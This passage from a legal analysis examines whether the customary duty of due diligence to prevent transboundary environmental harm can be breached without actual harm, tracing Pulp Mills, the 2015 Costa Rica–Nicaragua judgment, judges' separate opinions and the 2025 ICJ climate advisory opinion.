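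*Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa* argues that the restriction should have lasted until the Court gave judgment. Argentina had chosen Vinuesa as a judge for the case, as each party may when it has no national on the bench. He read Article 12 as obliging the two states to bring an unresolved dispute to the Court, and objected that the majority rewarded a state for negotiating in bad faith by letting it resume work once the talks had collapsed. The majority answered that the treaty does not give the Court the task of authorising projects. Its reading keeps one state from blocking the other's projects for years, but also lets a state go ahead after sitting through fruitless talks.

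All of Uruguay's procedural breaches had ended 21 months before the Botnia mill started operating. The ENCE mill is an even clearer example of a breach without harm. It was never built on the planned site, so it could not pollute the river, but Uruguay still breached its obligations by failing to inform the commission and notify Argentina. According to *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, the judgment means that a state can violate procedural obligations even when significant transboundary harm never occurs.

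These were treaty obligations, however, with deadlines and a named body to inform. They also concerned planned works, whereas the plant in the chemical plant example already exists when officials learn of the cracked tank in year 2. Without a treaty like the 1975 Statute, the downstream state would have to show that customary law required the other state to warn it. *Pulp Mills* is of limited help there, because the Court decided the point under the treaty, although it remarked that the treaty was in keeping with international law on co-operation.

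### Why procedure and substance stayed apart

Argentina argued that the procedural and substantive obligations were indivisible, so that a state that breached the first automatically breached the second. This mattered for the remedy because Argentina wanted the Botnia mill dismantled. Uruguay agreed that the procedural obligations existed to serve the substantive ones, but said that the Court should judge compliance with each separately.

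In paragraphs 71 to 79, the International Court of Justice concluded that states answer separately for their procedural and substantive obligations. It accepted that there was a "functional link" between the two, since both help states to prevent damage. The substantive obligations are broad, while the procedural ones are narrower and more specific, to help the states carry out the treaty through continuous consultation. But nothing in the treaty indicated that a state could satisfy its substantive obligations just by following the procedure, or that skipping the procedure automatically breached them. Protecting the river also did not excuse a state from consulting its neighbour. The Court added that the link can also break in practice when a state ignores the procedure and then abandons the project, as had happened with ENCE.

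This reasoning supports only half of the split reading. It shows that a state can breach a procedural obligation without breaching a substantive one, but not that a substantive breach requires harm. A state might be separately responsible for concealing a dangerous project and for licensing it carelessly, and it could do both before any damage occurs.

In the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), the two judges agreed that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but thought the majority had given too little weight to the link between procedure and substance. They argued that substantive principles such as equitable use and sustainable development are so elastic that compliance with the procedure becomes an "essential indicator" of compliance with the substance. If Uruguay had followed the steps, the two states might have chosen a better site. This claim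 is more modest than Argentina's and harder to rebut. A procedural failure could be evidence, though not proof, of carelessness, particularly when the neglected procedure was meant to produce information that a court later needs.

Vinuesa went further and found that Uruguay had committed substantive breaches before the mill opened, for example by authorising a mill at an environmentally sensitive site. He also relied on Article 27, which lets each state use the water for industry without prejudice to the procedure in Articles 7 to 12. The majority had treated Article 27 as substantive, so in his view a state that violated the procedure also violated Article 27. The Court did not expressly answer this argument. Its formal finding that Uruguay had breached no substantive obligations refers only to Articles 35, 36 and 41.

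Under the argument from Article 27, a state could commit a substantive breach without causing harm, but only because its failure to consult would also count as a substantive breach. The argument would not help a neighbouring state that had received every document and was complaining about poor inspections. Vinuesa's argument about the site would be more useful to that state because it concerns the quality of the licensing decision. But it requires proof that the site was unsuitable, which the majority did not think Argentina had provided.

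Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017) raise a different objection in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*. They call the division between procedure and substance artificial because it partly depends on timing. The Court said the procedural dispute concerned how Uruguay had authorised the mills, and the substantive dispute concerned compliance since the Botnia mill opened in November 2007. Yet a state must assess a project's effects before it starts, and the Court discussed that duty under both headings. The Court also classed the duty to co-ordinate protective measures through the river commission as substantive, although Maljean-Dubois and Richard consider it at least as much a procedural duty.

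Their criticism helps explain why the case can seem to make harm a condition of breach. If substantive claims begin only when a factory starts discharging waste, they will naturally depend on the waste's effects. But the Court did not keep strictly to its own dates. As part of the substantive claim, it examined the choice of site, the environmental assessment and the mill's technology, all of which Uruguay had dealt with before production began.

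### Due diligence under Article 41

In paragraph 101 the Court derived the duty to prevent harm from *Corfu Channel* and stated it in the usual terms, as a duty to use all available means to avoid significant damage. This formula is compatible with both the event reading and the conduct reading, since it includes both the effort a state must make and the damage that effort should avoid.

Paragraph 197 gives a more detailed account, which concerns Article 41 of the treaty. Under that article, each state undertakes to prevent pollution by prescribing appropriate rules and adopting appropriate measures. The International Court of Justice called this an obligation to act with due diligence. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. The Court then said that a state would be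 responsible if a claimant showed that the state had failed to act diligently and had therefore failed to take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules on an operator. It did not add that the failure must have caused harm.

This passage favours the conduct reading more than any other in the judgment. It covers the district office that has a sound law to apply but ignores a cracked tank. The Court also rejected Argentina's argument that Article 36, on co-ordinating measures to protect the ecological balance, imposed an obligation of result. It held that a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures is an obligation of conduct.

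Even so, the wording of Article 41 limits what paragraph 197 can show about customary law. A supporter of the event reading could invoke Ago's distinction between duties to take measures and duties to prevent an event. They would argue that Article 41 is the first kind, because its text refers to rules and measures, and that the general duty to prevent harm is the second. The Court did not draw that distinction. It introduced its discussion of Article 41 by recalling the general duty to respect other states' environments, and in paragraph 101 it had traced the principle of prevention to due diligence.

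The Court also cited its *Bosnian Genocide* judgment on the burden of proof and on reparation, but not on whether the event must occur. The omission proves little by itself, since the Court did not have to choose between the two approaches, but it means *Pulp Mills* is not a second authority for the view that a breach arises only once the event occurs.

### Assessment before construction

In paragraph 204, the International Court of Justice held that states now accept environmental impact assessment so widely that it may be considered a requirement of general international law. The requirement applies where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. The 1975 treaty did not mention such assessments, but the Court interpreted the treaty's duty to protect the river in light of later practice.

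The Court added that a state planning works liable to affect the river does not exercise due diligence if it fails to assess their potential effects. The assessment must come before the project starts, so a state that licenses a plant without one has already failed to exercise due diligence, even if the plant never harms the river. The Court also treated the assessment as necessary for proper compliance with Article 41, which it classed as substantive. On that reasoning, a state could breach a substantive obligation on the day it issues a licence, and the split reading would be wrong at least for Article 41.

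Uruguay had obtained assessments, so the Court never had to apply that reasoning to a state with none. It did consider whether the assessments were good enough, but it left each state to decide most of an assessment's content in its national law, having regard to the size of the project, its likely effects and the need for due diligence. The Court was satisfied that Botnia had evaluated four locations before choosing Fray Bentos, and that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks, although none of the instruments Argentina relied on required consultation.

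Vinuesa found this far too lenient. The evidence about the other locations came from a single page in a September 2006 study, more than a year and a half after Uruguay had authorised the mill. In his view, the consultations the majority relied on had also come too late to influence the decision. Maljean-Dubois and Richard likewise thought that the Court should have gone further on alternative sites and on consulting the people affected. A duty to assess is easy to enforce when a state has done no assessment, but harder when it has produced a thin report, because the neighbour then has to argue about the report's quality and *Pulp Mills* sets few minimum standards.

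The Court said that after a project starts, the state must also monitor its environmental effects, where necessary throughout the project's life. A neighbour could cite this in year 1 against a state that never sends anyone to the chemical plant. But the duty as stated concerns effects on the environment, and a tank that has not yet leaked may have no effects to monitor.

### The evidence from the river

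Argentina had to prove the facts it alleged. It argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach and that Uruguay should therefore have to show that the mill was harmless. The International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but refused to reverse the burden of proof. It then examined more than a year of measurements from the mill and the river.

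Botnia's privately owned mill had exceeded its limits on a few occasions. On 9 January 2008 its effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of adsorbable organic halogens, against a limit of 6. This is a standard measure of chlorinated compounds from pulp mills. But the permit allowed Botnia to average its results over a year, and Argentina had not shown that this was more than an isolated episode. The Court therefore did not treat the reading as proof that Uruguay had breached the treaty.

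Phosphorus, which feeds algae, was a larger problem. The river contained more of it than Uruguay's own water standard allowed. According to Uruguay's figures, which Argentina did not dispute, about 19,000 tonnes entered the river each year, and the mill contributed some 15 tonnes in 2008, less than a thousandth of the total. The mill's effluent averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre that year, well below the discharge limit of 5. The Court found no violation, because the mill's contribution was insignificant, the river had been high in phosphorus before the mill opened, and Uruguay was taking steps to offset the amount the mill added.

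A large algal bloom appeared on 4 February 2009. Argentina blamed nutrients from the mill, while Uruguay suggested sources upstream and extra sewage from a carnival in the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú. The Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the bloom. It also found too little evidence to connect the mill with increases in phenolic substances, dioxins and certain detergent residues.

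Vinuesa disagreed with the majority's reading of the evidence. He noted that phenolic substances at the drinking-water intake three kilometres downstream had been below the limit before the mill opened, but afterwards averaged three times the limit, with peaks about twenty times above it. He also pointed out that Argentina could not take samples from the Uruguayan side of the river or from the mill itself. The majority thought Argentina had suffered no disadvantage, because it had gathered much data of its own and could use Uruguay's.

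Al-Khasawneh and Simma were more concerned about the Court's ability to judge the measurements than about any one of them. Several scientists had spoken as members of the parties' legal teams, so nobody could question them as witnesses. The two judges thought the Court should have appointed its own experts, as it had done in *Corfu Channel*. They voted against the finding of no substantive breach because they could not tell from such evidence whether there had been one. Of the three judges who dissented on substance, therefore, only Vinuesa concluded that Uruguay had breached its substantive obligations.

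### Did the substantive claim need harm?

In paragraph 265, the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence, or that the mill's discharges had harmed living resources, water quality or the ecological balance. It therefore held that Uruguay had not breached Article 41.

Argentina's substantive claim failed on the evidence, and the Court did not hold that a breach requires harm. Argentina had proved neither carelessness nor harm, so it would have lost on either the event reading, which requires both, or the conduct reading, which requires only carelessness. The Court would have had to choose between the readings only if Argentina had proved carelessness but not harm.

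Some parts of the judgment give some support to the event reading. The Court said that the scope of the duty to prevent pollution depended on the treaty's definition of pollution, which refers to substances with harmful effects, and it spent most of its discussion of Article 41 on the state of the river. But the river commission's rules define harmful effects broadly enough to include risks to human health and threats to fishing. The Court also examined Uruguay's choice of site, its assessment and its technology separately from the water samples, which it could have skipped if the absence of proven harm had been enough to defeat the claim.

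Al-Khasawneh and Simma nevertheless complained that the majority had focused on past damage instead of future risk. They read Article 12 as involving the Court in the planning of a project, so that it could assess the danger before construction began. Vinuesa objected that the two states would have to wait until a factory was running to find out whether it polluted the river, and that the Court had ignored effects that might accumulate over the mill's 40-year life. The majority took this approach partly because the mill had been running for more than two years by April 2010, so the judges had measurements and less reason to rely on forecasts. The dissenters were still right that two years of clean samples provide little evidence about the risk of a rare accident or slow accumulation. Clean samples also don't show that officials have been careful, since a badly supervised mill can run well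 for two years.

### A declaration, but no dismantling

The Court held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Santiago Torres Bernárdez, the judge Uruguay had chosen, cast the only vote against. The Court held by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations. It unanimously rejected all the two governments' other requests.

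The International Court of Justice declared that Uruguay's procedural breaches were wrongful. It considered this declaration sufficient satisfaction, meaning a remedy, such as an apology or a formal finding, that does not restore or pay for anything. The Court did not order Uruguay to stop the breaches because they had ended with the negotiations in February 2006. It also considered dismantling the mill an inappropriate remedy, because Uruguay had been free to build after that date and had breached no substantive obligation. Argentina's claim for losses in tourism and agriculture failed because there was no substantive breach.

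The Court also declined to order guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future, because it presumes that states will act in good faith. Vinuesa thought this presumption hard to sustain because Uruguay had made the same omission with both mills. He quoted Uruguay's foreign minister, who told the Senate in November 2003 that referring the project to the river commission would mean giving up powers that the government intended to keep. Still, he did not think a separate order necessary, because the Court had already confirmed that both states must work through the commission.

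Maljean-Dubois and Richard blame this modest remedy on the division between procedure and substance. The division made Uruguay's failure to consult a past event with lasting effects, so the Court had no continuing wrong to end. They argue that if the Court had found a breach of a continuing substantive duty, it should have ordered the mill shut until there was new data or cleaner technology. They suspect that the Court wanted to protect a huge investment and reasoned backwards from that goal. That is a guess about motive, and there is a simpler explanation in the judgment. The Court had already held that Uruguay could build after the talks failed, so calling the late notification substantive would not by itself have made the finished mill unlawful.

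The period covered by Argentina's strongest procedural complaint had therefore ended three months before Argentina sued in May 2006. That July, the Court refused to halt construction while the case continued. A state that relies only on its right to be consulted may win its case without stopping the factory from being built.

Under the judgment, Uruguay still had a duty to monitor the mill and to make Botnia comply with Uruguayan rules and the river commission's standards. In July 2010 the two presidents agreed to set up a committee of two scientists from each country to assess the mill's environmental impact. As Maljean-Dubois and Richard observe, this gave Argentina the say it had wanted from the start. Argentina nevertheless threatened to return to the Court in 2013, after Uruguay allowed the mill to increase production.

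## Did the 2015 judgment on Costa Rica and Nicaragua make harm a condition?

Argentina proved neither carelessness nor harm in *Pulp Mills*, so the Court did not have to say whether a substantive breach requires both. It came closer to the question in 2015, when Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had carelessly built a road beside a Nicaraguan river. The Court dismissed that claim because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, without deciding whether the builders had been careless. But it held unanimously that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the road's effects before building it. Together, the two findings seem to fit the split reading closely.

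### The river and the road

The San Juan River runs about 205 kilometres from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. The border follows the Costa Rican bank along much of the river, so the water there belongs to Nicaragua. About 30 kilometres from the sea, the river divides into the Colorado and the Lower San Juan. The Colorado takes about 90 per cent of the water and lies wholly in Costa Rica.

On 18 October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the San Juan River to make it easier to navigate. It also cut a channel through a small area of wetland that both states claimed, and sent soldiers there. Costa Rica sued a month later. In December 2010 Costa Rica began building Route 1856, a road planned to run 159.7 kilometres, 108.2 of them along the river. Nicaragua sued over the road a year later, and the Court joined the two cases.

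The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) awarded the disputed wetland to Costa Rica and held Nicaragua responsible for violating Costa Rican sovereignty there. That finding did not depend on due diligence, because Nicaragua's own personnel had entered the land. The environmental claims concerned what each state had done on its own side of the border.

### Three steps before the digging starts

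In paragraph 104 the Court set out what due diligence requires of a state planning an activity that could harm another state's environment. Before starting, the state must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk. *Pulp Mills* had required an assessment for industrial activities, and the Court extended the requirement to any activity that carries such a risk.

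The Court found that Nicaragua's dredging programme, as planned in 2006, posed no risk of significant harm to the Colorado River or to Costa Rica's wetlands. Nicaragua therefore did not have to assess the effects across the border, and so did not have to notify or consult Costa Rica either. Costa Rica also failed to prove actual harm. Nicaragua estimated that the dredging had diverted less than 2 per cent of the Colorado's water, and Costa Rica offered no higher figure. The Colorado's flow had fallen between 2011 and 2014, but Costa Rica admitted that there might be other causes, notably low rainfall.

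Costa Rica's counsel said the government had made a preliminary assessment of the road when it decided to build. He produced no evidence of one, so the Court itself assessed the risk as things stood at the end of 2010. About half of the stretch beside the river was entirely new construction. About half of the stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank and nearly 18 kilometres within 50 metres, and in places the road came within 5 metres of the water. Builders would often work on slopes, and almost a quarter of the road would cross land that had been forest. Storms or earthquakes could wash more soil into the river, and there were protected wetlands on both sides of the border. The Court concluded that the road carried a risk of significant transboundary harm.

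Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from making an environmental impact assessment, because Nicaraguan troops were occupying the wetland and it might have to evacuate people living along the river. The Court was not persuaded, because the road would take years to finish and reached only part of the area, and the government had declared the emergency in February 2011, after work had begun. The judges left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state, but held that an exemption in Costa Rican law did not affect the international obligation.

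Costa Rica had also produced studies in 2012, 2013 and 2015, but these examined stretches of road that it had already built. An assessment has to come before construction so that it can influence the design. The Court therefore found Costa Rica in breach, and it did so before considering whether any sediment had harmed the river.

### At most 2 per cent of the sediment

Nicaragua's substantive claim was largely that Costa Rica had built the road badly. It said that Costa Rica had cleared forest next to the river, cut unstable slopes, left piles of earth out in the rain and failed to build proper drains. Costa Rica replied that erosion was natural, that the road added very little to it and that it had been carrying out repairs since 2012.

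Nicaragua's main expert estimated that the road sent between 190,000 and 250,000 tonnes of sediment into the river each year, while Costa Rica estimated about 75,000. Costa Rica put the river's total load at 12,678,000 tonnes a year, and an expert for Nicaragua put it at roughly 13,700,000. The highest estimate for the road is just under 2 per cent of the lower estimate for the river. Without choosing between the experts, the Court accepted 2 per cent as the maximum and held that it could not infer significant harm from that, particularly as the river's load varied so much naturally.

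Nicaragua argued that any measurable effect was significant, and that the river was already overloaded with sediment, so every extra tonne did harm. The International Court of Justice rejected the first argument and found no proof of the second, since nobody had established a limit that the river had exceeded as a result of the road's sediment. It also considered the shape of the riverbed, navigation, dredging costs, fish and water quality, and found no proof of significant harm on any of these points. The few direct measurements Nicaragua had from its own river, taken in 2011 and 2012, showed no significant effect from the road.

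This way of measuring harm can favour a state that pollutes an already dirty river. If the downstream river in the chemical plant example already carried a heavy load of the same chemical, a slow leak might add too little to count as harm. The neighbour would then need evidence of a threshold, which it may not have if nobody has studied the river.

In paragraph 217 the Court stated that Nicaragua had not proved significant transboundary harm, and that its claim under the substantive obligations of customary law "therefore" failed. *Pulp Mills* contains no equivalent step, because the Court also found no conclusive evidence of a lack of diligence in that case. In 2015 the Court did not rule on detailed allegations of careless construction, which it would have had to do if careless construction were enough for a breach.

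The way Nicaragua framed its case may explain the omission. Nicaragua claimed that the road had damaged its river, and asked the Court to declare that Costa Rica had breached an obligation not to damage Nicaraguan territory. A claimant that alleges damage and cannot prove it normally loses, whatever the law on carelessness that does no damage. The Court's heading for this part of the judgment likewise refers to an obligation "not to cause" significant transboundary harm. But the summary at the front of the judgment describes the same claim as one about due diligence to prevent such harm, which suggests that the Court saw little difference between the two.

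As well as alleging past damage, Nicaragua argued that Costa Rica's failure to meet construction standards exposed Nicaragua to future harm, and that lorries might spill toxic materials into the river. The Court dismissed the argument about spills as speculative and added that it failed to show any harm. The Court did not separately address the argument about construction standards. So the pleadings explain most of the judgment but not quite all of it.

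The judgment also gives few reasons. In dismissing the substantive claim, the Court did not rely on Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility or on its statement in *Bosnian Genocide* that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. It did not explain why failing to assess a road's environmental impact can be a breach without harm while failing to drain the road cannot, although it had derived the duty to assess from due diligence.

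### Donoghue's single duty

In the simpler account that Donoghue (2015) gave in *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue*, customary law contains one governing duty, to exercise due diligence in preventing significant transboundary environmental harm. This obligation of conduct applies to every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring after completion. A state that fails to exercise diligence in the planning phase can be responsible even if no other state suffers material damage. If it fails to exercise diligence in a later phase and causes harm, it has breached the same duty and must also make reparation for the damage. She therefore saw no use in the labels "procedural" and "substantive".

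Donoghue's view is close to the conduct reading, but it does not directly address the cracked tank. She said expressly that a state can breach its duty in the planning phase even if no damage occurs. For later phases, she discussed only carelessness that causes harm. Her reasoning implies that careless operation is a breach even without harm, since the duty is the same throughout, but she did not say so. She also set aside ultra-hazardous activities and private activities that are not attributable to the state, though she noted that much of her opinion would apply to a state that authorises a risky activity.

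Donoghue was not confident that the practice and legal beliefs of states supported a specific customary rule on impact assessment, in addition to the general duty of diligence. But she did not think many states would escape responsibility as a result, because a state that went ahead with a dangerous project without studying the risk would find it hard to explain its decision. She also doubted the specific duties to notify and consult the Court had formulated. Each government was accusing the other of breaching such duties, so neither had any reason to show the Court evidence that the duties did not exist.

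### Is assessment a duty of its own?

John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen as a judge in the dredging case, took the opposite view of impact assessment. Dugard (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, argued that the duty to assess is independent, and that due diligence is only the standard of care for carrying it out. He noted that the Prevention Articles, the 1992 Rio Declaration and two treaties all set out the requirement without mentioning due diligence. One of those treaties, the Convention on Biological Diversity, supports him less than he suggests, because the Court held in the same judgment that Article 14 does not itself oblige a state to assess a project before starting it.

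Dugard preferred an independent duty to assess risk partly because it is definite. A state either assessed the risk before it started or it didn't, whereas it can satisfy a general duty of diligence in many ways. He also feared that if the duty to assess came from due diligence, a state could argue afterwards that it had never owed any diligence because no harm had occurred.

Hisashi Owada agreed with Donoghue about the source of the duty. *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada* describes due diligence as a "holistic process" and assessment as one important part of it, not a separate obligation. Owada contrasted the Court's cautious wording in *Pulp Mills* with a 2011 advisory opinion from the law of the sea tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, which called assessment a general obligation under customary law. He voted for every conclusion in the 2015 judgment.

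The disagreement matters for the timing of a breach. If Dugard is right, Costa Rica breached a separate duty to assess, and its breach is not evidence about the duty to prevent harm. If Owada is right, Costa Rica can only have breached the duty of due diligence itself by omitting the assessment, and it did so without any proof of harm. Owada did not draw this conclusion, but his view is difficult to reconcile with the split reading. The text of the judgment gives him some support, because the Court introduced the assessment as something a state must do "to fulfil its obligation to exercise due diligence".

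### Judging an old risk by what happened later

Dugard thought the Court had made the mistake he feared, but only in the dredging case, where he believed it had used evidence of how the works turned out to infer that there had been no risk in 2006. In the road case, it assessed the risk as of 2010 separately from the harm Nicaragua could prove in 2015.

His evidence on the wetlands is fairly strong. Nicaragua's documents from 2006 covered its own environment but not Costa Rica's wetlands. In 2011 an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention, the main treaty on wetlands, warned that dredging would alter wetlands in both countries and recommended studying the effects before work began. Nicaragua dismissed the mission's report as an unfinished draft. An expert for each side accepted that Nicaragua had since scaled down the dredging programme. Costa Rica's expert, Colin Thorne, had first called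 the risks of continuing it serious, but he was less critical in 2015 because the programme had shrunk.

The Court did at least ask the right question, since it referred to the programme "planned in 2006" and noted that Nicaragua's study had predicted no significant effect on the Colorado. It can also be reasonable to use later evidence to assess an earlier risk. Measurements of how the river divides its water in 2015, for example, are probably some guide to how it divided in 2006. But if a small programme does no harm, that is weak evidence about the danger of the larger one that Nicaragua had originally planned. The Court dealt with the wetlands in a couple of sentences, so it is unclear which kind of evidence persuaded it.

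The same distinction applies to the chemical plant. Suppose engineers examine the old tank after the firm has replaced it and find that the crack was shallow and could never have spread. That finding is relevant to how large the risk was, although the officials still have to answer for what they knew at the time. Replacing the tank removed the danger, just as Nicaragua reduced its dredging, but it does not show how large the danger had been.

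An independent duty to assess may not solve the problem, although Dugard hoped it would. Risk triggers the duty on his account too, so a court could still decide with hindsight that there had been no risk and therefore no duty. The solution is to judge the risk on the information that the state had, or should have obtained, when it acted. A court can do that whether it treats assessment as a separate duty or as part of due diligence.

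### Brunnée's two duties

Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, had always taught that procedural duties are both part of the duty to prevent harm and independent of it, so that failing to assess environmental impact could breach both duties. In her commentary for the European Society of International Law, she wrote that the judgment made her doubt that the Court agreed.

Brunnée reads the Court as separating two duties. A state must take diligent steps to prevent significant transboundary harm, which the Court treats as a matter of procedural obligations. A state must also take diligent steps not to cause such harm, and carelessness alone does not breach this second duty. Brunnée thinks this last point is clearly correct, but she is troubled because international environmental lawyers have commonly regarded a procedural failure as a breach of the harm prevention duty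 itself, whether or not harm occurs. She concludes that the Court made progress by clarifying when the procedural duties arise, but lost some of that progress by obscuring how they relate to due diligence.

Her distinction makes the judgment consistent. A state can breach a duty not to cause harm only by causing harm. If paragraph 217 concerns only that duty, it leaves open whether carelessness alone breaches the duty of due diligence.

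But Brunnée's distinction helps only if the duty to take preventive steps includes more than procedure. Inspecting a plant, draining a road and ordering a firm to repair a tank all help prevent harm, but they are not assessment, notification or consultation. If the duty includes such steps, a state can breach it by poor supervision alone, and the conduct reading is right about that duty. If it includes only the three procedural steps, Brunnée's distinction is the same as the split reading.

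Brunnée leans towards the wider version. She writes of a positive duty to protect the environment, which includes the substantive steps that diligence may require once a state knows of a risk. Some passages of the judgment also support this version. The Court said that Costa Rica should have carried out the assessment so that the road's design and construction would minimise the risk. That purpose would make little sense if the state were free to ignore the results. The Court also expected Costa Rica to continue its repair works, in keeping with a due diligence obligation to monitor the road's effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved any harm.

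However, the Court could have applied the wider duty but did not. Nicaragua complained about drains and unstable slopes, which are failures to take preventive steps, and the Court considered them only as possible causes of harm. The customary rule it quoted from *Pulp Mills* is also a single formula, which requires a state to use all available means to avoid activities that cause significant damage. Brunnée's distinction therefore fits what the Court did better than what it said. It shows how a later court could adopt the conduct reading without overruling the 2015 judgment, but not that the 2015 judgment adopted it. *Harm Prevention*, a chapter in a handbook on international environmental law, still says it is unclear whether a lack of diligence without actual harm breaches the rule.

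### When the firm replaces the tank

In the version of the chemical plant example where the firm replaces the tank in time, the neighbour's best claim under the 2015 judgment concerns the original licence. If there was a risk of significant harm and the state of origin licensed the plant without considering whether an accident could harm the country downstream, it was in breach from the start, regardless of what later happened to the tank. The 2015 case concerned a road built by the Costa Rican government itself, but the court had already applied the requirement in *Pulp Mills* to a state that authorises private factories.

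If the state did assess the plant properly before licensing it, the neighbour has a weaker case than the split reading suggests. The Court's three steps apply when a state is planning an activity, and the duty to notify arises only after an assessment confirms a risk. A crack that appears years later does not fit that sequence. The Court declined to consider whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never made the assessment that would have come first. Brunnée finds it unclear whether this was because the steps must always follow one another or because the missing assessment had already shown a lack of diligence, but she thinks the first interpretation more likely. Under that interpretation, a state that never studies a risk would avoid the separate duty to warn its neighbour about it.

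Donoghue tried to avoid that result by reading the judgment as leaving open a duty to notify at other times, whenever due diligence requires it. Costa Rica, for instance, could hardly have assessed the effects on the San Juan without first approaching Nicaragua, since only Nicaragua could take samples from the river or allow others to. On her reading, officials who learn of the crack in year 2 may well have to warn the neighbour then. The neighbour could also cite *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania's duty to warn arose from its knowledge of the mines, not from an earlier study.

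The neighbour's complaint that officials failed to order a repair would probably fail, because a court that followed paragraph 217 would dismiss it on the ground that the tank had done no harm. Nicaragua pleaded that Costa Rica had damaged its river. To avoid dismissal on that ground, the neighbour should instead plead that the state of origin knew of a serious danger and failed to take reasonable steps to reduce it. The 2015 judgment does not decide whether such a claim would succeed.

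## Did the 2025 climate opinion settle the question?

The 2015 judgment left open whether a state breaches its duty when it knows of a serious danger and fails to take reasonable steps to reduce it, but no harm follows. Ten years later, in an advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called that kind of failure an internationally wrongful act. It added that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. The opinion is the best authority so far for the conduct reading, but it does not settle the question, because climate change was already causing harm and the judges declined to discuss when a breach begins.

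### The General Assembly's two questions

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are for states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate. Harrison's *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* reports that more than ninety states and international organisations sent written submissions, and that many of them took part in two weeks of hearings in December 2024. The Court's reply of 23 July 2025, published in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), was unanimous on every point.

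The Court held that the customary duty to prevent harm also protects the climate, tracing the duty through *Trail Smelter*, *Corfu Channel*, *Pulp Mills* and the 2015 judgment. It rejected some participants' argument that the duty covers only pollution that crosses directly from one country into another, and not a process to which every country contributes. When the Court explained how a state breaches the duty, it was therefore interpreting the same rule that governs the chemical plant, although it applied that rule to a far larger danger.

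### A duty that begins with risk

In paragraph 274 the Court held that the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. It binds states where no harm has yet occurred but significant harm may follow, or where some harm has occurred and more may come. The state of origin therefore owes its neighbour due diligence in year 1, when nobody inspects the plant, if a plant of that kind carries a risk of significant harm.

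Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, considers this a crucial clarification of the earlier cases. But it does not by itself show that a state can breach the duty before damage occurs. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court also held that the duty begins with a serious risk, yet it required genocide to occur before a state could be in breach. On the event reading, a state can owe a duty in year 1, when the risk arises, and breach it only in year 3, when the damage occurs.

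More surprisingly, the authorities the Court cited in paragraph 274 for requiring a risk of harm include paragraph 217 of the 2015 judgment, in which it had dismissed Nicaragua's claim because harm was not proven. The judges may have come to understand that paragraph differently, or they may simply have included an unnecessary reference. They did not repeat that a substantive claim fails unless the claimant proves harm.

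The Court also treated small contributions differently. In 2015 it had found no significant harm from a road that supplied at most 2 per cent of a river's sediment. In paragraph 276 of the climate opinion, it accepted that individually insignificant activities can together create a significant risk, and that states must assess these cumulative effects. A neighbour whose river already carries a heavy load of the same chemical can now argue that a slow leak adds to a significant risk. It would not have to prove that the river had already passed some limit, which Nicaragua had been unable to prove.

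In paragraph 289, the Court described one general duty with substantive elements, such as taking appropriate measures, and procedural elements, such as notifying and consulting. States exercise due diligence through both. This is close to the single duty Donoghue proposed in 2015. But the Court then repeated from *Pulp Mills* that states may have to answer for the two kinds of obligation separately, and in paragraph 295 it called them distinct.

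Brunnée thinks the Court wanted to overcome the old division into two categories, which she finds conceptually unconvincing. The judges kept the categories, but they did not attach a harm condition to only one of them, as they would have had to do to support the split reading.

### Carelessness as the wrongful act

The Court said in paragraph 409 that a state is not responsible merely because it did not achieve the desired result, but is responsible if it fails to take all measures within its power to prevent the significant harm. It ended the paragraph with the broader statement that a state that does not exercise due diligence in its duty to prevent significant harm to the environment "commits an internationally wrongful act entailing its responsibility".

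Together with paragraph 289, this covers the cracked tank. Ordering a repair is an appropriate measure, so it belongs to the substantive side of due diligence. If officials know about the crack and order nothing, they have failed to exercise due diligence, which is a wrongful act. The state of origin would then be in breach in year 2 both for leaving the tank unrepaired and for not telling its neighbour.

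A supporter of the event reading can reply that most of paragraph 409 comes from paragraph 430 of *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), where the Court explained that harm is not enough for a breach. That leaves open whether harm is necessary, and the Court held in paragraph 431 that it was. The reply works against the first half of paragraph 409 but less well against the last sentence, which is general and unqualified. In 2025 the Court also quoted paragraph 430 twice when it introduced the harm prevention duty, without adding the condition from paragraph 431 either time. It even relaxed the 2007 requirement that a state "manifestly failed" to take the measures within its power, by leaving out "manifestly".

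Paragraphs 427 and 428 address some participants' argument that a state cannot be held responsible for emissions by private companies. The Court replied that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its own obligations, not the emission itself. A state might commit such a breach by failing to take appropriate action, for example in how it licenses fossil fuel exploration or subsidises fossil fuels. Because due diligence includes regulating private actors, the Court saw no need to attribute a company's conduct to the state. As Christina Voigt explains in Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), the issue is how the state itself performs as a regulator.

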